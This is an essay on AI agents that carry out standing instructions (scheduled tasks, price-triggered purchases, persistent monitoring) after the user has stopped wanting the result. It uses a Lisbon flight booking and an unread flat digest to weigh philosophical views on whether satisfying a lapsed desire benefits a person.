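# AI agents that carry out instructions after the user has stopped wanting the result

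## Standing instructions and the question they raise about benefit

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that acts for its user as well as answering questions. It can search the web, sort mail, fill in forms and, with permission, spend money. A standing instruction is an order to an agent that stays in force over time, such as a recurring task or an action that waits for some condition. A user's goal has lapsed if she no longer wants the result but never cancelled the instruction. An agent that then finishes the job does what she told it to do, but it is harder to say whether this benefits her. Philosophers have argued for decades, without agents in mind, over whether a person can benefit from getting something she has stopped wanting.

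### How agents hold an instruction over time

An agent system saves a standing instruction as a text description of the job, together with a trigger. When the trigger fires, the system starts the language model again and gives it the text to act on. The model does not run during the wait, which may last months. Products on the market in late 2026 differ mostly in what sets off the trigger.

The simplest trigger for a standing instruction is a set time. OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that run once or recur, up to once an hour on paid plans. Each task has a title, instructions and a schedule, which can be set to "Never end". Gemini Spark, Google's personal agent, works in much the same way. According to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, a user who fills in the form by hand must supply a name, a time and instructions. The schedule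 stays in the time zone where the user created it, so someone who moves abroad keeps getting her morning summary according to her old time zone until she asks for a change.

Other instructions take effect when an event occurs. A ChatGPT task can respond to a new message in Gmail or Slack, and its owner reviews the trigger, condition and prompt before it starts. ChatGPT also has monitoring tasks, which check for changes, use the results of earlier runs, and stop at an end condition if one is set. Gemini Spark can watch an inbox or a topic. In one of Google's examples, the user tells it to report every new food pop-up in their city and suggest a time to visit.

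Some of these instructions end in a purchase. Amazon invites customers to tell its shopping assistant to buy a pair of headphones when they are 30% off. The assistant checks the price regularly and, when the price reaches the target, either alerts the customer or completes the order with her default payment method. She consents once, by ticking a box marked "Auto Buy" while setting up the request, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* (Rufus is the assistant's earlier name). ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts* adds that the request stays active for up to six months unless she cancels it, and that she can cancel an order within 24 hours of the assistant placing it. Google is more cautious with its price-tracking checkout. When the price drops, it notifies the user and always asks her to review the purchase before the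 agent pays.

In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, a line of "always-on agents" (*Introducing dots*). Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*) and can keep working towards the user's goals after she closes the chat. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists watching for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences among a dot's "ongoing responsibilities".

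The clearest public view of how a persistent agent sleeps and resumes comes from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* reported that Wired had found a "Persistent mode" in the program's public code in August 2026, and a blog post, *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI*, went through the text that would govern it. OpenAI had not switched the mode on for users when the post appeared. Before each sleep, the agent records the goal, the recent status, the criteria for completion and the time of the next check-in. It usually wakes after one to three minutes when work is active, and later when progress is slow, then checks the situation and either acts or goes back to sleep. Running persistently does not widen what the agent may do, so it must still ask before going beyond its authorisation. If the user has asked for ongoing monitoring,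 the agent may not end the task early on its own. This rule guards against giving up too soon, but it would also keep the agent watching long after the user had stopped caring.

These records store the goal as the user gave it, but have no place to note whether she still wants the result. Codex's completion criteria come closest, but they define when a job is finished, and the user may stop wanting it before then. Gemini Spark sorts schedules into ongoing, paused and completed, and one the user has lost interest in is still listed as "ongoing". ChatGPT can even hold a standing task that nobody asked for, since connecting a bank account may automatically create a weekly finances update.

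Several features stop old tasks for reasons other than whether the user still wants the result. ChatGPT may pause an inactive task, and it pauses a task when the user deletes its chat. Amazon's six-month limit depends on elapsed time. Gemini Spark pauses schedules when a subscription ends. OpenAI sensibly advises users to pause tasks they no longer need, but this will tend not to help people who have forgotten the task exists. Requiring approval works better because it prompts the user just before the agent acts. ChatGPT may require approval before a task sends a message or changes outside data, and Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes an agent designed to ask before it makes purchases. But the same page warns that if a schedule runs while the user is offline, she may not be able to stop an unintended action.

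A dot might in principle do more than this, since OpenAI advertises it as learning what matters to its user. But it would have to infer from her behaviour that she had lost interest, because she has told it nothing.

### A flight to Lisbon and a digest of flats

Watching airfares is among the first uses people suggest for these agents. Fox News' *8 seriously annoying tasks you can hand off to an AI agent* (2026) begins with the chore of checking the same fare every morning. Suppose that in March a user tells her agent to book a return flight to Lisbon the first time it costs under €90, and gives it the means to pay. She would like a few days in the city for their own sake.

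By autumn she no longer wants to go to Lisbon, although nothing has put her off and she would still agree that it sounds nice. She has told nobody, partly because she never actually decided against going. This is tacit abandonment, which means ceasing to want something without telling the agent, and often without noticing. In November the fare falls to €80, which meets the condition she set, and the agent can pay.

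Some of the products above would have stopped before paying. The March order would have expired in September under a six-month limit like Amazon's, and Google's checkout would have required a second approval. The example assumes an agent whose orders don't expire and don't need a second approval, because the benefit of finishing the job is easiest to examine when nothing prevents the agent from finishing it. Whether her permission from March still covers the payment is a separate question.

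It matters that she is indifferent to the trip and does not dread it. If she had come to hate the idea, the booking would go against something she wants now, and most people would agree, without needing a theory, that the agent had done her a disservice. As it is, the reasons against booking are the €80, a few days of her time and whatever else she might have done with them. It is unclear whether there is any reason in favor of booking.

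The second example has lower stakes. In the same week in March she asked for a weekly digest of Lisbon flats. She liked having the list to hand, whether or not she read it. The digest still arrives, but she no longer opens it. It takes up only a line in her inbox and a little of her plan's usage allowance. Without the money and travel of the first example, there is little downside to distract from the question of whether the digest benefits her. If getting what one used to want is good for a person, each digest she has left unread over the past weeks has benefited her slightly.

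### The desire theory of well-being

A person's well-being is how well her life goes for her, as opposed to how admirable or useful to others it is. The desire theory of well-being holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied, whether or not she knows they are. In the handbook chapter *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the philosopher Heathwood counts it among the leading theories and traces much of its rise to economists, who came to equate well-being with the satisfaction of preferences. Most of its defenders agree that satisfying a stronger desire brings a greater benefit, but they agree less on whether it matters how long the person has had the desire.

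Much of the theory's appeal comes from an idea Heathwood takes from Peter Railton, that what is good for someone must have some connection with what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that a person could benefit from being given things that don't appeal to her and never will. The theory is also natural to apply to agents, whose job is to get users what they say they want.

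The desire theory uses "satisfied" in a technical sense. A desire is satisfied just when the thing desired comes about, even if the person never has the feeling that "satisfaction" usually refers to. Suppose the fare had dropped at three in the morning in April, while the user still wanted to go. The booking would have satisfied her desire for the ticket as soon as it went through. Her pleasure at finding the confirmation at breakfast would have been separate from that satisfaction.

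Some desire theorists think that this makes it too easy for something to count as a benefit. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease that people believe to be fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. On the unrestricted theory, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible. To avoid this result, Heathwood has proposed counting only satisfactions that the person is aware of. One objection is that this restriction implies that a spouse's secret affair does no harm to someone who never finds out and never feels its effects. The restriction also would not settle the Lisbon case, because the airline will send a confirmation and the user will know that she has a ticket she no longer wants.

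A different restriction does affect the example: desire theorists usually hold that only intrinsic desires count, meaning desires for things for their own sake. Heathwood illustrates why with a woman who wants snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her coming trip. The snow falls after she has had to cancel, and it seems to have done her no good. A plane ticket is also only a means, so if it goes unused, it doesn't benefit the user on any view about past desires. The example is therefore a serious one only if she would use the ticket, perhaps because she dislikes wasting things.

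In one sense she would then want to go after all, since she would be disposed to get on the plane. Heathwood separates this thin, behavioural sense of wanting from finding a thing truly appealing, and suggests that the second may be the one that matters for well-being. She found the trip truly appealing in March but no longer does.

### The timing question

To state the problem, let t_d be the time when she wants the trip, and t_o the time when what she wanted happens. t_d begins in or before March and ends sometime in the autumn, on a day no one could name. Strictly, t_o is the date she is in Lisbon, a little after the November booking, but we can treat November as t_o because she has stopped wanting the trip by both dates.

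If the fare had dropped in April and the trip had followed in May, t_d and t_o would have overlapped, and any desire theorist who counts the trip at all would count it as a benefit. With the trip in November, they do not overlap. The timing question is when, if ever, a person benefits if the desire and its object exist at different times. Someone who thinks the user benefits must also say whether this happens in March, when she wanted the trip, in November, when she gets it, or at some other time.

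The theory as defined so far does not settle the question. It requires that someone desire a thing and that the thing come about, and by November both conditions have been met. A desire theorist still has to specify whether the desire must last until the thing comes about. Concurrentism requires this, while prior-desire views do not.

Richard Brandt thought the fundamental difficulty for the whole approach was that people's desires change. Someone may now want an event that she did not want before and will later wish had not happened. Heathwood gives the example of a man who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but becomes strongly averse to it as the day nears. It seems better for him not to jump, however long and strongly he used to want to. Heathwood takes this to suggest that we can completely ignore past desires when working out what benefits someone.

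The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the man now strongly wants not to jump, and that desire could outweigh the old one even if the old one still counted for something. The Lisbon case involves no such aversion. If the March desire still has any force in November, it should show here, because so little opposes it.

A desire can also come after the time of its object. Heathwood considers a version in which the man stays on the ground and then regrets it for years, and asks whether it would have been in his interests to make himself jump. Similarly, the user might fly to Lisbon out of thrift, walk down to the river on the first evening and find that she is very glad to be there. She would then have a new desire that is satisfied while she has it, so any desire theorist can say that she benefits. The benefit comes from what she wants in Lisbon, not from what she wanted in March.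 An agent might reasonably book the trip in the hope that this will happen, but it would then be acting on a guess about her future wishes rather than honouring her past ones.

### Why other theories do not face the question in this form

Hedonism, the view that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, does not need t_d to assess the booking. The booking is good for the user if she would enjoy the trip more than whatever she would otherwise do with the time and money, and bad for her if she would spend three days bored and rained on. Her wish in March matters only as evidence of what she is likely to enjoy. Some hedonists explain pleasure in terms of desire, holding roughly that an experience is pleasant when the person having it wants to be having it, but this desire occurs at the same time as the experience.

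Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whatever their attitude to them. On these theories, the trip's value depends on what it would contain. A visit to an old friend in Lisbon, or an afternoon that taught her some history, would be as good for her in November as in April. Under hedonism or an objective-list theory, the unread digest does her no good, because it brings no pleasure and imparts no knowledge. Only a theory that gives weight to desire allows that it might still do her some good. Such theories include the hybrids Heathwood mentions, which combine subjective and objective elements. If a hybrid theory counts the satisfaction of desire as one good among several, the timing question still arises for that good.

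## The case that completion does not benefit the user

Several philosophers who accept the desire theory would deny that the November trip to Lisbon does the user any good in itself, because by then she no longer wants to go. Their arguments apply whether or not she dislikes the trip.

### Wanting a thing while getting it

The simplest argument comes from concurrentism, which requires the desire and its object to exist at the same time. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, makes this requirement part of what it means to satisfy a desire. If someone wants fame today but gets it tomorrow, after she has stopped wanting it, her desire for fame was never satisfied. On his account, the benefit depends on how strongly and for how long she wants the thing while she is getting it. How long she wanted it beforehand makes no difference.

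We can write this as a sum. Let s(t) be the strength of the user's desire for the trip on day t. Let o(t) be 1 on each day of the trip and 0 on every other day. The benefit B of the trip, added up over all the days of her life, is then

B = Σ s(t) × o(t)

If she had gone for three days in May and had wanted to be there with a strength of 5, B would be 15. In November, o(t) is again 1 for three days, but s(t) is 0, so B is 0. The months in which she wanted to go add nothing, because o(t) was 0 then.

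Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, argues for concurrentism from the size of the benefit. A desire theorist would most naturally measure how much someone benefits at a moment by how strongly she wants the thing at that moment. Not wanting something is wanting it with a strength of zero, so anyone who thinks that the user benefits in November must explain how a desire of zero strength produces a benefit greater than zero. A defender of prior-desire views could reply that the size of the benefit depends on the strength of the user's desire in March. That is still a fact about her own attitudes, so the argument is not decisive, but the defender must give up the most natural measure.

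Concurrentism also explains why people can be disappointed when they get what they wanted. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick compared some objects of desire to "Dead Sea apples", which turn to dust and ashes when bitten. Heathwood applies the idea to a gadget ordered from a late-night infomercial. The gadget does the buyer no good if he no longer wants it when it arrives, but it benefits him if he is glad to see it and stays pleased with it. An agent that buys headphones months after its user asked for them may likewise deliver something the user no longer wants and won't benefit from.

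A concurrentist can give full weight to desires the user will have next year, provided that she will have them when they are fulfilled. In Heathwood (2006), *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, a man will want pushpin, a children's game, for only one more day, and will then want poetry for the rest of his life. A permanent supply of poetry is better for him than one of pushpin, because he will want the poetry while he has it.

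One drawback of concurrentism is that it treats a whim and a long-standing ambition alike if they are equally strong on the day. In *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) considers the charge that desire theories misjudge fleeting desires, long-standing desires and changes in a desire's strength, starting with a simple form of concurrentism. In the Lisbon case, concurrentism implies that a user who had dreamed of the city for twenty years and lost interest a week before the flight would benefit exactly as much from the trip as someone who had never thought of going, which some readers will find hard to accept.

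### Gary's posting to Japan

Heathwood's skydiving example doesn't show whether a lost desire still counts for anything, because the person also has a new aversion that opposes it. A better test would be a case in which nothing has replaced the lost desire.

Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, describes a case. At twenty-one, Gary loves Japanese culture and wants to live in Japan, so he joins a Japanese company hoping it will send him there. By his late twenties he has completely lost interest. When he is thirty, the company posts him to Japan for two years, and he goes. Choo stipulates that Gary is neutral about living there and could satisfy his other desires equally well in either country. Choo judges that living in Japan does not in itself make Gary any better off.

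The Lisbon booking has the same structure. Gary's joining the company corresponds to the user's giving the agent its order in March, since each sets up an arrangement that could fulfil a wish later and that outlasts the wish. Gary's posting corresponds to the booking. His employer presumably has its own reasons for sending him, whereas the agent acts because the user told it to, but a desire theorist does not need to care how the desired thing comes about.

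A more important difference is that Gary loses nothing he cares about because of the posting, while the user loses €80 and a few days. To make the cases match, suppose someone refunds her fare and she had nothing else to do that weekend. Anyone who shares Choo's reaction to Gary should then deny that the trip is good for her simply because she wanted it in March.

It is hard to separate that reaction from the other ways Gary might benefit, though. Two years in Japan would bring him friends, food and perhaps a new language, which he could easily enjoy. Those benefits would come from what he wants or enjoys at thirty, so we can't use them to judge the value of satisfying his wish from nine years earlier. The unread digest of Lisbon flats is a better test, because any benefit from it could come only from satisfying a wish the user no longer has.

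Choo admits that not everyone shares these intuitions. Many of the people he discussed his cases with did, at least if they were already sympathetic to the desire theory or counted satisfied desires among the good things in life. This is weak evidence, since it comes from informal conversations with people who mostly accepted the theory's starting point. He also considers whether Gary's wish was conditional on his still having it later, and thinks Gary gains nothing either way. Because some people don't share the intuitions, he offers a second argument from general principles.

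### Looking for a time when she benefits

If the trip benefits the user, we should be able to ask when. In *Well-Being at a Time*, Bradley (2016) argues that the two obvious answers, when she takes the trip and when she wanted it, are both implausible. Suppose a friend asks the user in November how her life is going. It would be strange for her to reply that it is going great because, in Bradley's words, "I am now getting things I used to want but no longer care about." To show that the earlier answer fails too, Bradley imagines a girl who wants to be an astronaut and becomes one as an adult. Nobody would conclude from her later career that she had a wonderful childhood.

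Choo turns these two thoughts into principles taken from other philosophers of well-being. One is Dale Dorsey's *synchronic resonance constraint*, on which a person benefits at a given time only if she has the relevant desire at that time. This applies Railton's idea moment by moment, which seems natural if that idea is meant to stop things from counting as good for people who are indifferent to them.

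According to Eden Lin's *all-conditions-met principle*, a person receives a benefit at a given time only if every necessary condition for it holds then or held earlier. An academic whose tenure application will succeed next month doesn't have tenure today. Likewise, a desire theorist who thinks a benefit requires both a desire and its object should not date the benefit before both have occurred.

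Together, the principles imply that the trip cannot benefit the user at any time. From March until her interest fades, she wants the trip but has not taken it, so the all-conditions-met principle rules out a benefit. In the weeks before the trip, she neither wants it nor has taken it. Once she is in Lisbon, both conditions have been met at some time, but she no longer wants the trip, so the synchronic resonance constraint rules out a benefit then and afterwards.

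Choo tests six answers to the timing question against the two principles. The table below gives his results and adds what each answer implies about the Lisbon trip.

| View | When the trip benefits her | Meets the synchronic resonance constraint | Meets the all-conditions-met principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of desire | While she wanted to go | Yes | No |
| Time of object | During the trip | No | No |
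| Later time (whichever of desire and object comes later) | During the trip | No | Yes |
| Fusion (both periods taken together as one time) | At the combined period, but in neither part alone | No | Yes |
| Choo's view | Never | Yes | Yes |
| Concurrentism | Never | Yes | Yes |

The time-of-object view violates the all-conditions-met principle when a desire is about the past. If someone wants an event to have happened, this view dates the benefit to the time of the event, before she had the desire. In the Lisbon case, the view conflicts only with the synchronic resonance constraint, as the later-time view does.

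The principles restrict when someone can benefit, so they show only that there is no time at which the user benefits. The trip might still make her life as a whole go better without making any part of it go better. Bradley notes that a concurrentist could say something like this, though it would mean that a person might have an excellent life with no good moments in it. The concurrentist can avoid this result by denying, as Heathwood does, that there is any benefit when the desire and its object do not overlap in time.

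Choo agrees that there is no benefit at all, for three reasons. Gary does not seem to benefit even timelessly. It would be odd if satisfying other desires benefited people at particular times but satisfying desires like Gary's did not. And the desire and its object each have a date, so a benefit that arises from them without one would need explaining. The first reason relies on the intuition that not everyone shares. The other two show that timeless benefits would be strange, but not that they are impossible. Someone willing to accept that strangeness can hold both principles and still think that the booking does the user some good.

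### Where the two views disagree

Choo's view and concurrentism give different results when the desire comes after its object. Choo describes Helen, who loved karaoke at university but didn't care whether she sang well. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. Choo thinks that if she did, this is good for her at fifty, when she has the desire. Concurrentism implies that it does her no good, because she didn't have the desire while she was singing.

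Choo calls his position "no-future time-of-desire". On this view, a person can benefit from having a desire about the past or present satisfied, and she benefits while she has the desire. But she cannot benefit from having a desire about the future satisfied if she no longer has it when what she desired happens. Bradley and Heathwood had noticed this option before Choo defended it at length. Bradley called it the "later desire" view and judged it nearly as plausible as concurrentism. Heathwood suggested that people can often be aware that a desire about the past or present is satisfied, but cannot yet experience the satisfaction of one about the future.

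The two views also rest on different ideas of what it takes for something to resonate with a person. Bradley thinks that the thing must both attract the person and be happening at the time she benefits. Choo replies that people can be attracted to things in the past or future. Life in Japan resonated with Gary at twenty-one, and a past performance can resonate with Helen at fifty. But Gary was not yet living in Japan at twenty-one, and by thirty that life no longer appealed to him.

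This disagreement has no effect on standing instructions. A user can only instruct an agent to do something in the future, so the desire behind an instruction comes before the result. If the desire has gone when the result arrives, both views imply that satisfying it brings no benefit. If the desire lasts, both allow a benefit, so it can still make sense to plan ahead or to give an agent a job that takes months.

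The trip could still benefit the user if she later forms a new desire. Suppose that at sixty she wants to have seen Lisbon when she was younger. On Choo's view, the November trip would then benefit her at sixty, while on concurrentism it would not. But this benefit, like any delight she might take in the city on arrival, would depend on a new desire and not on the one she lost.

### Distance in space and distance in time

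The strongest objection to concurrentism is that it treats distance in time differently from distance in space. Most desire theorists believe that an event can be good or bad for someone who is far away from it, and they can't easily give up that claim. In Choo's example, he is in Singapore and wants his wife, an astronaut on the moon, not to cheat on him. If she does, that is bad for him. If the user can benefit from an event a thousand miles away, it seems arbitrary to insist that she can't benefit from one that happens several months after she stopped wanting it.

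Bradley, who once used this argument himself, now thinks that space and time differ in a relevant way. We have a concept of how well someone is doing at a time, which we use when we ask about someone's day or compare this year with last year, but we have no matching concept for places. People don't say "I am better off here than there", unless perhaps they mean a part of the body. So when we ask how things are going for the user now, we have good reason to look only at what is happening now.

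Choo answers that this conflates two questions, when a person benefits and whether she can benefit if her desire and its object occur at different times. Having an answer to the first does not commit us to answering no to the second. An analogy with space shows why the questions are separate. Perhaps it makes no sense to ask where Choo is harmed by his wife's affair, but desire theorists still agree that an event on the moon can harm him. They have settled whether distance prevents harm without saying where the harm occurs.

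Choo's argument is stronger than Bradley's. Bradley explains how time could matter to well-being when space does not, but he doesn't show that a desire and its object must occur at the same time. Helen's case gives some reason to think that they need not.

Even so, the objection does little to show that the Lisbon booking benefits the user. Choo can accept that distance in time is irrelevant, since on his view Helen benefits from performances some thirty years earlier. The trip fails to benefit the user because of the order of events, as she stopped wanting it before it happened. To show that she benefits, an objector would have to reject one of Choo's two principles or accept that a benefit can occur at no time.

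Bradley raises another problem for concurrentism. A baseball fan stranded in Antarctica has lost track of the months. The fan wants the Yankees to win the World Series, and they win it in October. On concurrentism, the win makes the fan better off if it is now October, but not if it is September or November. Bradley finds it hard to believe that the month could matter to someone so cut off from the game. The example leads him to suspect that well-being depends more on enjoyment than on desire, and he recommends concurrentism only to people committed to a desire theory. The problem does not apply to the Lisbon case, because the fan wants the win throughout, while the user has stopped wanting the trip. If Bradley is right about enjoyment, her wish in March matters even less.

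### Reasons to act on a lost desire

Derek Parfit asked whether people have any reason to act on desires they no longer have. From the age of seven until he was twenty-four, he wanted most of all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, although he never decided that poetry was less worthwhile than he had thought. Parfit thought most people would find it hard to believe that he then had a strong reason to write poems because he had wanted to for so many years.

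Parfit's example fits tacit abandonment well. The Lisbon user still agrees that the trip sounds nice, just as Parfit still thought well of poetry, but she has become interested in other things. It is easy to see why someone can ignore an ambition she now thinks was foolish. If an old desire gives no reason for action even when the person still thinks well of its object, it is unlikely to give one when she has rejected it.

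Luper (2005), in *Past desires and the dead*, describes Parfit's thesis as the claim that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. Luper argues that Parfit can hold this thesis without concluding that, because the dead no longer care about anything, it doesn't matter how events after a person's death affect her desires. He argues that this inference depends on an ambiguity. But he ends by doubting Parfit's case for the thesis. Mark Vorobej had already argued against Parfit, in a 1998 paper (abstract on PhilArchive), that people may have reason to satisfy certain past desires.

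This dispute bears only indirectly on whether the booking benefits the user, because a person can have a reason to do something that does her no good, such as keeping a promise. Even if Vorobej is right that some past desires give reasons, it doesn't follow that satisfying them makes anyone better off. Parfit was also asking what someone should do about his own past desires. An agent acts for another person, and the order she gave it might matter in a way that a private ambition does not.

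### A booking the user never notices

Forrester adds to concurrentism what he calls the awareness requirement. To benefit at a time, a person must be aware at that time both that something has come about and that she wants it. This awareness involves conscious knowledge, so someone who wrongly believes that she has got what she wants does not meet the requirement.

Forrester illustrates the combined view with an author under a repressive regime who has his manuscript smuggled abroad. In one version of the story, the author loses interest in publication before the book comes out, then hears that it has appeared and feels indifferent. In the other, he still wants the book published when it comes out, but never learns that it has. Forrester thinks the author gains nothing in either version, because he never wants the book published and knows that it has been at the same time.

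The Lisbon user who reads her confirmation in November resembles the author who has lost interest. If she never notices the confirmation, she meets neither of Forrester's conditions. The booking would then be useless to her on almost any theory, because she would not take the flight.

The digest shows better what the awareness requirement adds, because the user wanted to have the list available whether or not she read it. Suppose that in April, while she still wanted it, a mail filter hid every issue from her. Concurrentism alone implies that she would have benefited each week without knowing it. Forrester's view implies that she would not have benefited until she found the issues, and would never have benefited if she had lost interest by then. He gives a similar example in which someone wants a friend to be promoted. The friend is promoted but doesn't mention it, the two fall out badly,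 and the person hears the news only after ceasing to care.

One of Forrester's arguments for the awareness requirement is that people who reject it should happily take a dollar to forget that all their desires are satisfied. An opponent might reply that people also want to know their desires are satisfied, and that forgetting would frustrate this desire. Forrester answers with a dog that wants its owner to be home while the owner is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to *know* that the owner is home, yet it seems to gain nothing until it finds out. That is a good reply, but hedonists can explain the example equally well by saying that the dog is pleased only when it finds its owner. The case against the Lisbon trip does not need the awareness requirement. Forrester's view matters more for jobs that the user still wants done and that an agent finishes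 without telling her.

### Why a worthless trip need not be a harmful one

None of these arguments shows that the booking harms the user. Heathwood distinguishes what is bad in itself for a person from what is bad for her all things considered. The trip is bad in itself if a life containing it is worse for her than an otherwise identical life without it. It is bad all things considered if her life would go worse with the booking than without it, counting all the consequences.

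On concurrentism and on Choo's view, satisfying her March desire in November neither benefits nor harms her. Any harm must come from the money and time the booking uses, or from what it displaces. If she has since promised the weekend to her sister, the booking may also frustrate her present wish to keep that promise. Heathwood's gadget buyer can be worse off in the same way, even if he is pleased with his purchase, because he broke his budget to pay for it. The digest uses almost no money or time and displaces almost nothing, so an agent that keeps sending it does her almost no harm.

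Similarly, the user loses nothing merely because a goal she no longer has goes unfulfilled. If the agent had not noticed the fare in November, she would have kept her money and missed only what she might have come to enjoy in Lisbon. Her earlier wish for the trip is therefore not enough to show that the booking benefited her.

The old desire can still be useful as evidence because, as Heathwood points out, what a person used to want is often a decent guide to what she wants now or will want later. The agent in the example does not know that the user's interest has faded, and for all it can tell, she would still be delighted to take the trip she ordered in March. On the views in this section, booking the flight could be good for her only if that is true or if she would enjoy Lisbon anyway.

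## The case that completion still benefits the user

Defenders of prior-desire views think the November trip does the user some good simply because she wanted it in March, but they disagree about when it benefits her. Some hold that it benefits her in the spring, when she wanted it, others that it does so while she is in Lisbon, and a few that the benefit doesn't occur at any particular time.

### Wishes that depend on lasting

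The user's wish may have been conditional on its own persistence, meaning that she wanted the thing only if she would still want it when it came. Someone who plans on Monday to eat out on Friday usually has this sort of wish, since she wants to go only if she still feels like it on Friday. If the user wanted Lisbon in this way, the November trip does not satisfy her March wish, and Choo notes that on all the competing views she then gains nothing from it.

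Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, uses this point to answer Richard Brandt, who imagined his six-year-old son deciding to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Brandt thought that nobody planning for the boy's lifelong good needs to consider this wish. Dorsey replies that such a wish is almost always conditional on the boy still having it at fifty. But he thinks people can also have unconditional wishes about the future. A philosopher might want to be teaching in forty years, even if he will be indifferent to it by then, and Dorsey thinks it would make sense for him to take steps now to make that happen.

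Most wishes for a holiday seem closer to the roller coaster example than to the career example. If so, prior-desire views support fewer late bookings than one might expect. We can't tell from the instruction which kind of wish the user had, because she would write "book the first return flight under €90" in either case. To test the views fairly, suppose her wish was unconditional. Perhaps she felt in March that she had put off seeing Lisbon for too long, and wanted to go this year even if she had lost interest by autumn.

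### A better spring

Dorsey defends the *time-of-desire view*, which holds that something benefits a person at the times when she wants it, regardless of when it happens. In his example, he wants in January 2010 to climb Mount Everest in 2012, but loses that desire in 2011. If he climbs it anyway, the climb benefits him in 2010, when he wanted it. On this view, the November trip makes the user's spring and summer go better than if she had never travelled.

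Dorsey reaches this view by elimination, starting from two ideas that he thinks attract people to the desire theory. The first is Railton's, that what is good for someone must appeal to her. The second, which he calls the *distance allowance*, is that something can benefit her even if she never experiences it. A father who wants his efforts to help his children succeed is better off if they do, even if he never finds out. A patient who wants the truth about her condition is worse off if her doctors lie to her, even if she never discovers it.

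Dorsey thinks each idea rules out a rival view. If the trip benefited the user in November, it would benefit her when it did not appeal to her. Concurrentism avoids this problem, but Dorsey finds it arbitrary to allow distance in space but not in time. The remaining option is that the trip benefits her at the time when she cares about it.

However, Dorsey considered only three answers to the timing question. Choo's later view also respects both ideas, yet it denies that the November trip benefits the user. Dorsey's argument therefore shows at most that if the trip benefits her at some time, that time is the spring. Dorsey also argues that a desire theory ought to count desires about the future because we have so many of them. Choo replies that the number of desires of a given kind is irrelevant. If a drug made everyone care less about the present, satisfying their few remaining desires about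 it would matter as much as before.

The time-of-desire view does better than concurrentism at distinguishing a whim from a long-standing ambition. Let s(t) again be the strength of the user's desire on day t, and let h be 1 if she ever takes the trip and 0 if she doesn't. The benefit is then

B = h × Σ s(t)

If she wants the trip with a strength of 5 on each of the 200 days from 15 March to 30 September, B is 1,000. A user who had wanted to visit Lisbon for twenty years would gain far more, and one who had wanted to for only one afternoon would gain very little.

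But the same sum appears to make delay better for the user. If she had travelled in mid-May and her desire had ended there, B would have been only about 300, so an agent that took until November would have done her more than three times as much good. Bradley suspects that a similar view of Donald Bruckner's makes it better to want things that take a long time to happen. Dorsey discusses a related case, in which a man of thirty wants never to get Alzheimer's disease. He gets it at fifty in one life and at seventy-nine in another, and dies at eighty in both. On the time-of-desire view, the earlier onset seems better, because the man then spends fewer years with a desire that will be frustrated. Dorsey answers that anyone who wants to avoid the disease would also want to have it for as short a time as possible, and that the disease itself would frustrate many other desires. Similarly, the user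 presumably also wanted to go soon, and the delay frustrated that desire. This reduces the problem, but by this sum the slow agent still does more good for a user who did not mind when she went.

### Improving a past that is over

Many people will find it hard to accept that a payment in November could make April go better. Dorsey discusses Bradley's example of Kate, a pianist who practises hard all September for a concert at the end of the month. Bradley finds it natural to say during the concert that Kate is benefiting from her work now, and strange to say that the concert is making her better off earlier in the month. If the concert did make her better off earlier, he thinks, it would be hard to see her as sacrificing present well-being for future well-being when she practises.

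Dorsey replies that Kate did make sacrifices, because she missed evenings with friends that would have been good for her. Whether early September was worse for her overall depends on whether she wanted those evenings more than she wanted the concert to go well. If she wanted the concert more, he thinks it is reasonable to say her success made the month good. The month may have felt like a slog, but a desire theorist who accepts the distance allowance cannot treat that feeling as decisive.

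Dorsey is right that the user's spring can have gone better without feeling better. But Bradley's objection does not depend on feelings, because one can object simply that by the end of April the user had not got what she wanted. Dorsey accepts that some people will reject his judgement about Kate whatever he says, and thinks the disagreement is then about the desire theory as a whole.

Bruckner (2013), in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, arrives at the same view by a more gradual route. Bradley sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

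1. Lenny wants a long kiss, lasting from moment 0 to moment 12, and gets it. He is getting what he wants the whole time, so he benefits the whole time.
2. In another version, something interrupts the kiss at moment 5. Lenny wanted a long kiss, so he was never getting what he wanted, even before the interruption. What happens later can therefore affect whether he benefits earlier.
3. Olivia wants, all day, to work all day, and she does. She is getting what she wants in the morning, partly because of what she will do in the afternoon, so she benefits in the morning.
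4. Paul wants, all day, to submit a paper by six in the evening, and he does. Since later events can affect how well Olivia's morning goes, there seems to be no reason to deny that they can affect Paul's. He too benefits in the morning.

Paul still wants to submit the paper when he does so, whereas the user has lost interest by November. But if Paul's morning goes well because he wanted to submit the paper then and did submit it that evening, it should make no difference if he stopped caring at five o'clock. The same argument would then apply to the user's spring, when the user still wanted the result.

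Bradley rejects the step from Olivia to Paul because in the morning Olivia is already doing part of what she wants, while Paul will only get what he wants later. Bruckner replies that if Paul's success did not count towards how well off he was in the morning, nothing later could make his morning desire count for or against him. Bradley answers that Paul might benefit from submitting the paper without benefiting in the morning.

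The user is more like Paul than Olivia. She wanted a few days in the city, and her agent's fare checks throughout the spring were only a means to them, rather than the first part of getting what she wanted. Bruckner's argument is more persuasive for a job whose early stages the user wants for their own sake, such as a year-long project that her agent finishes after she has lost interest.

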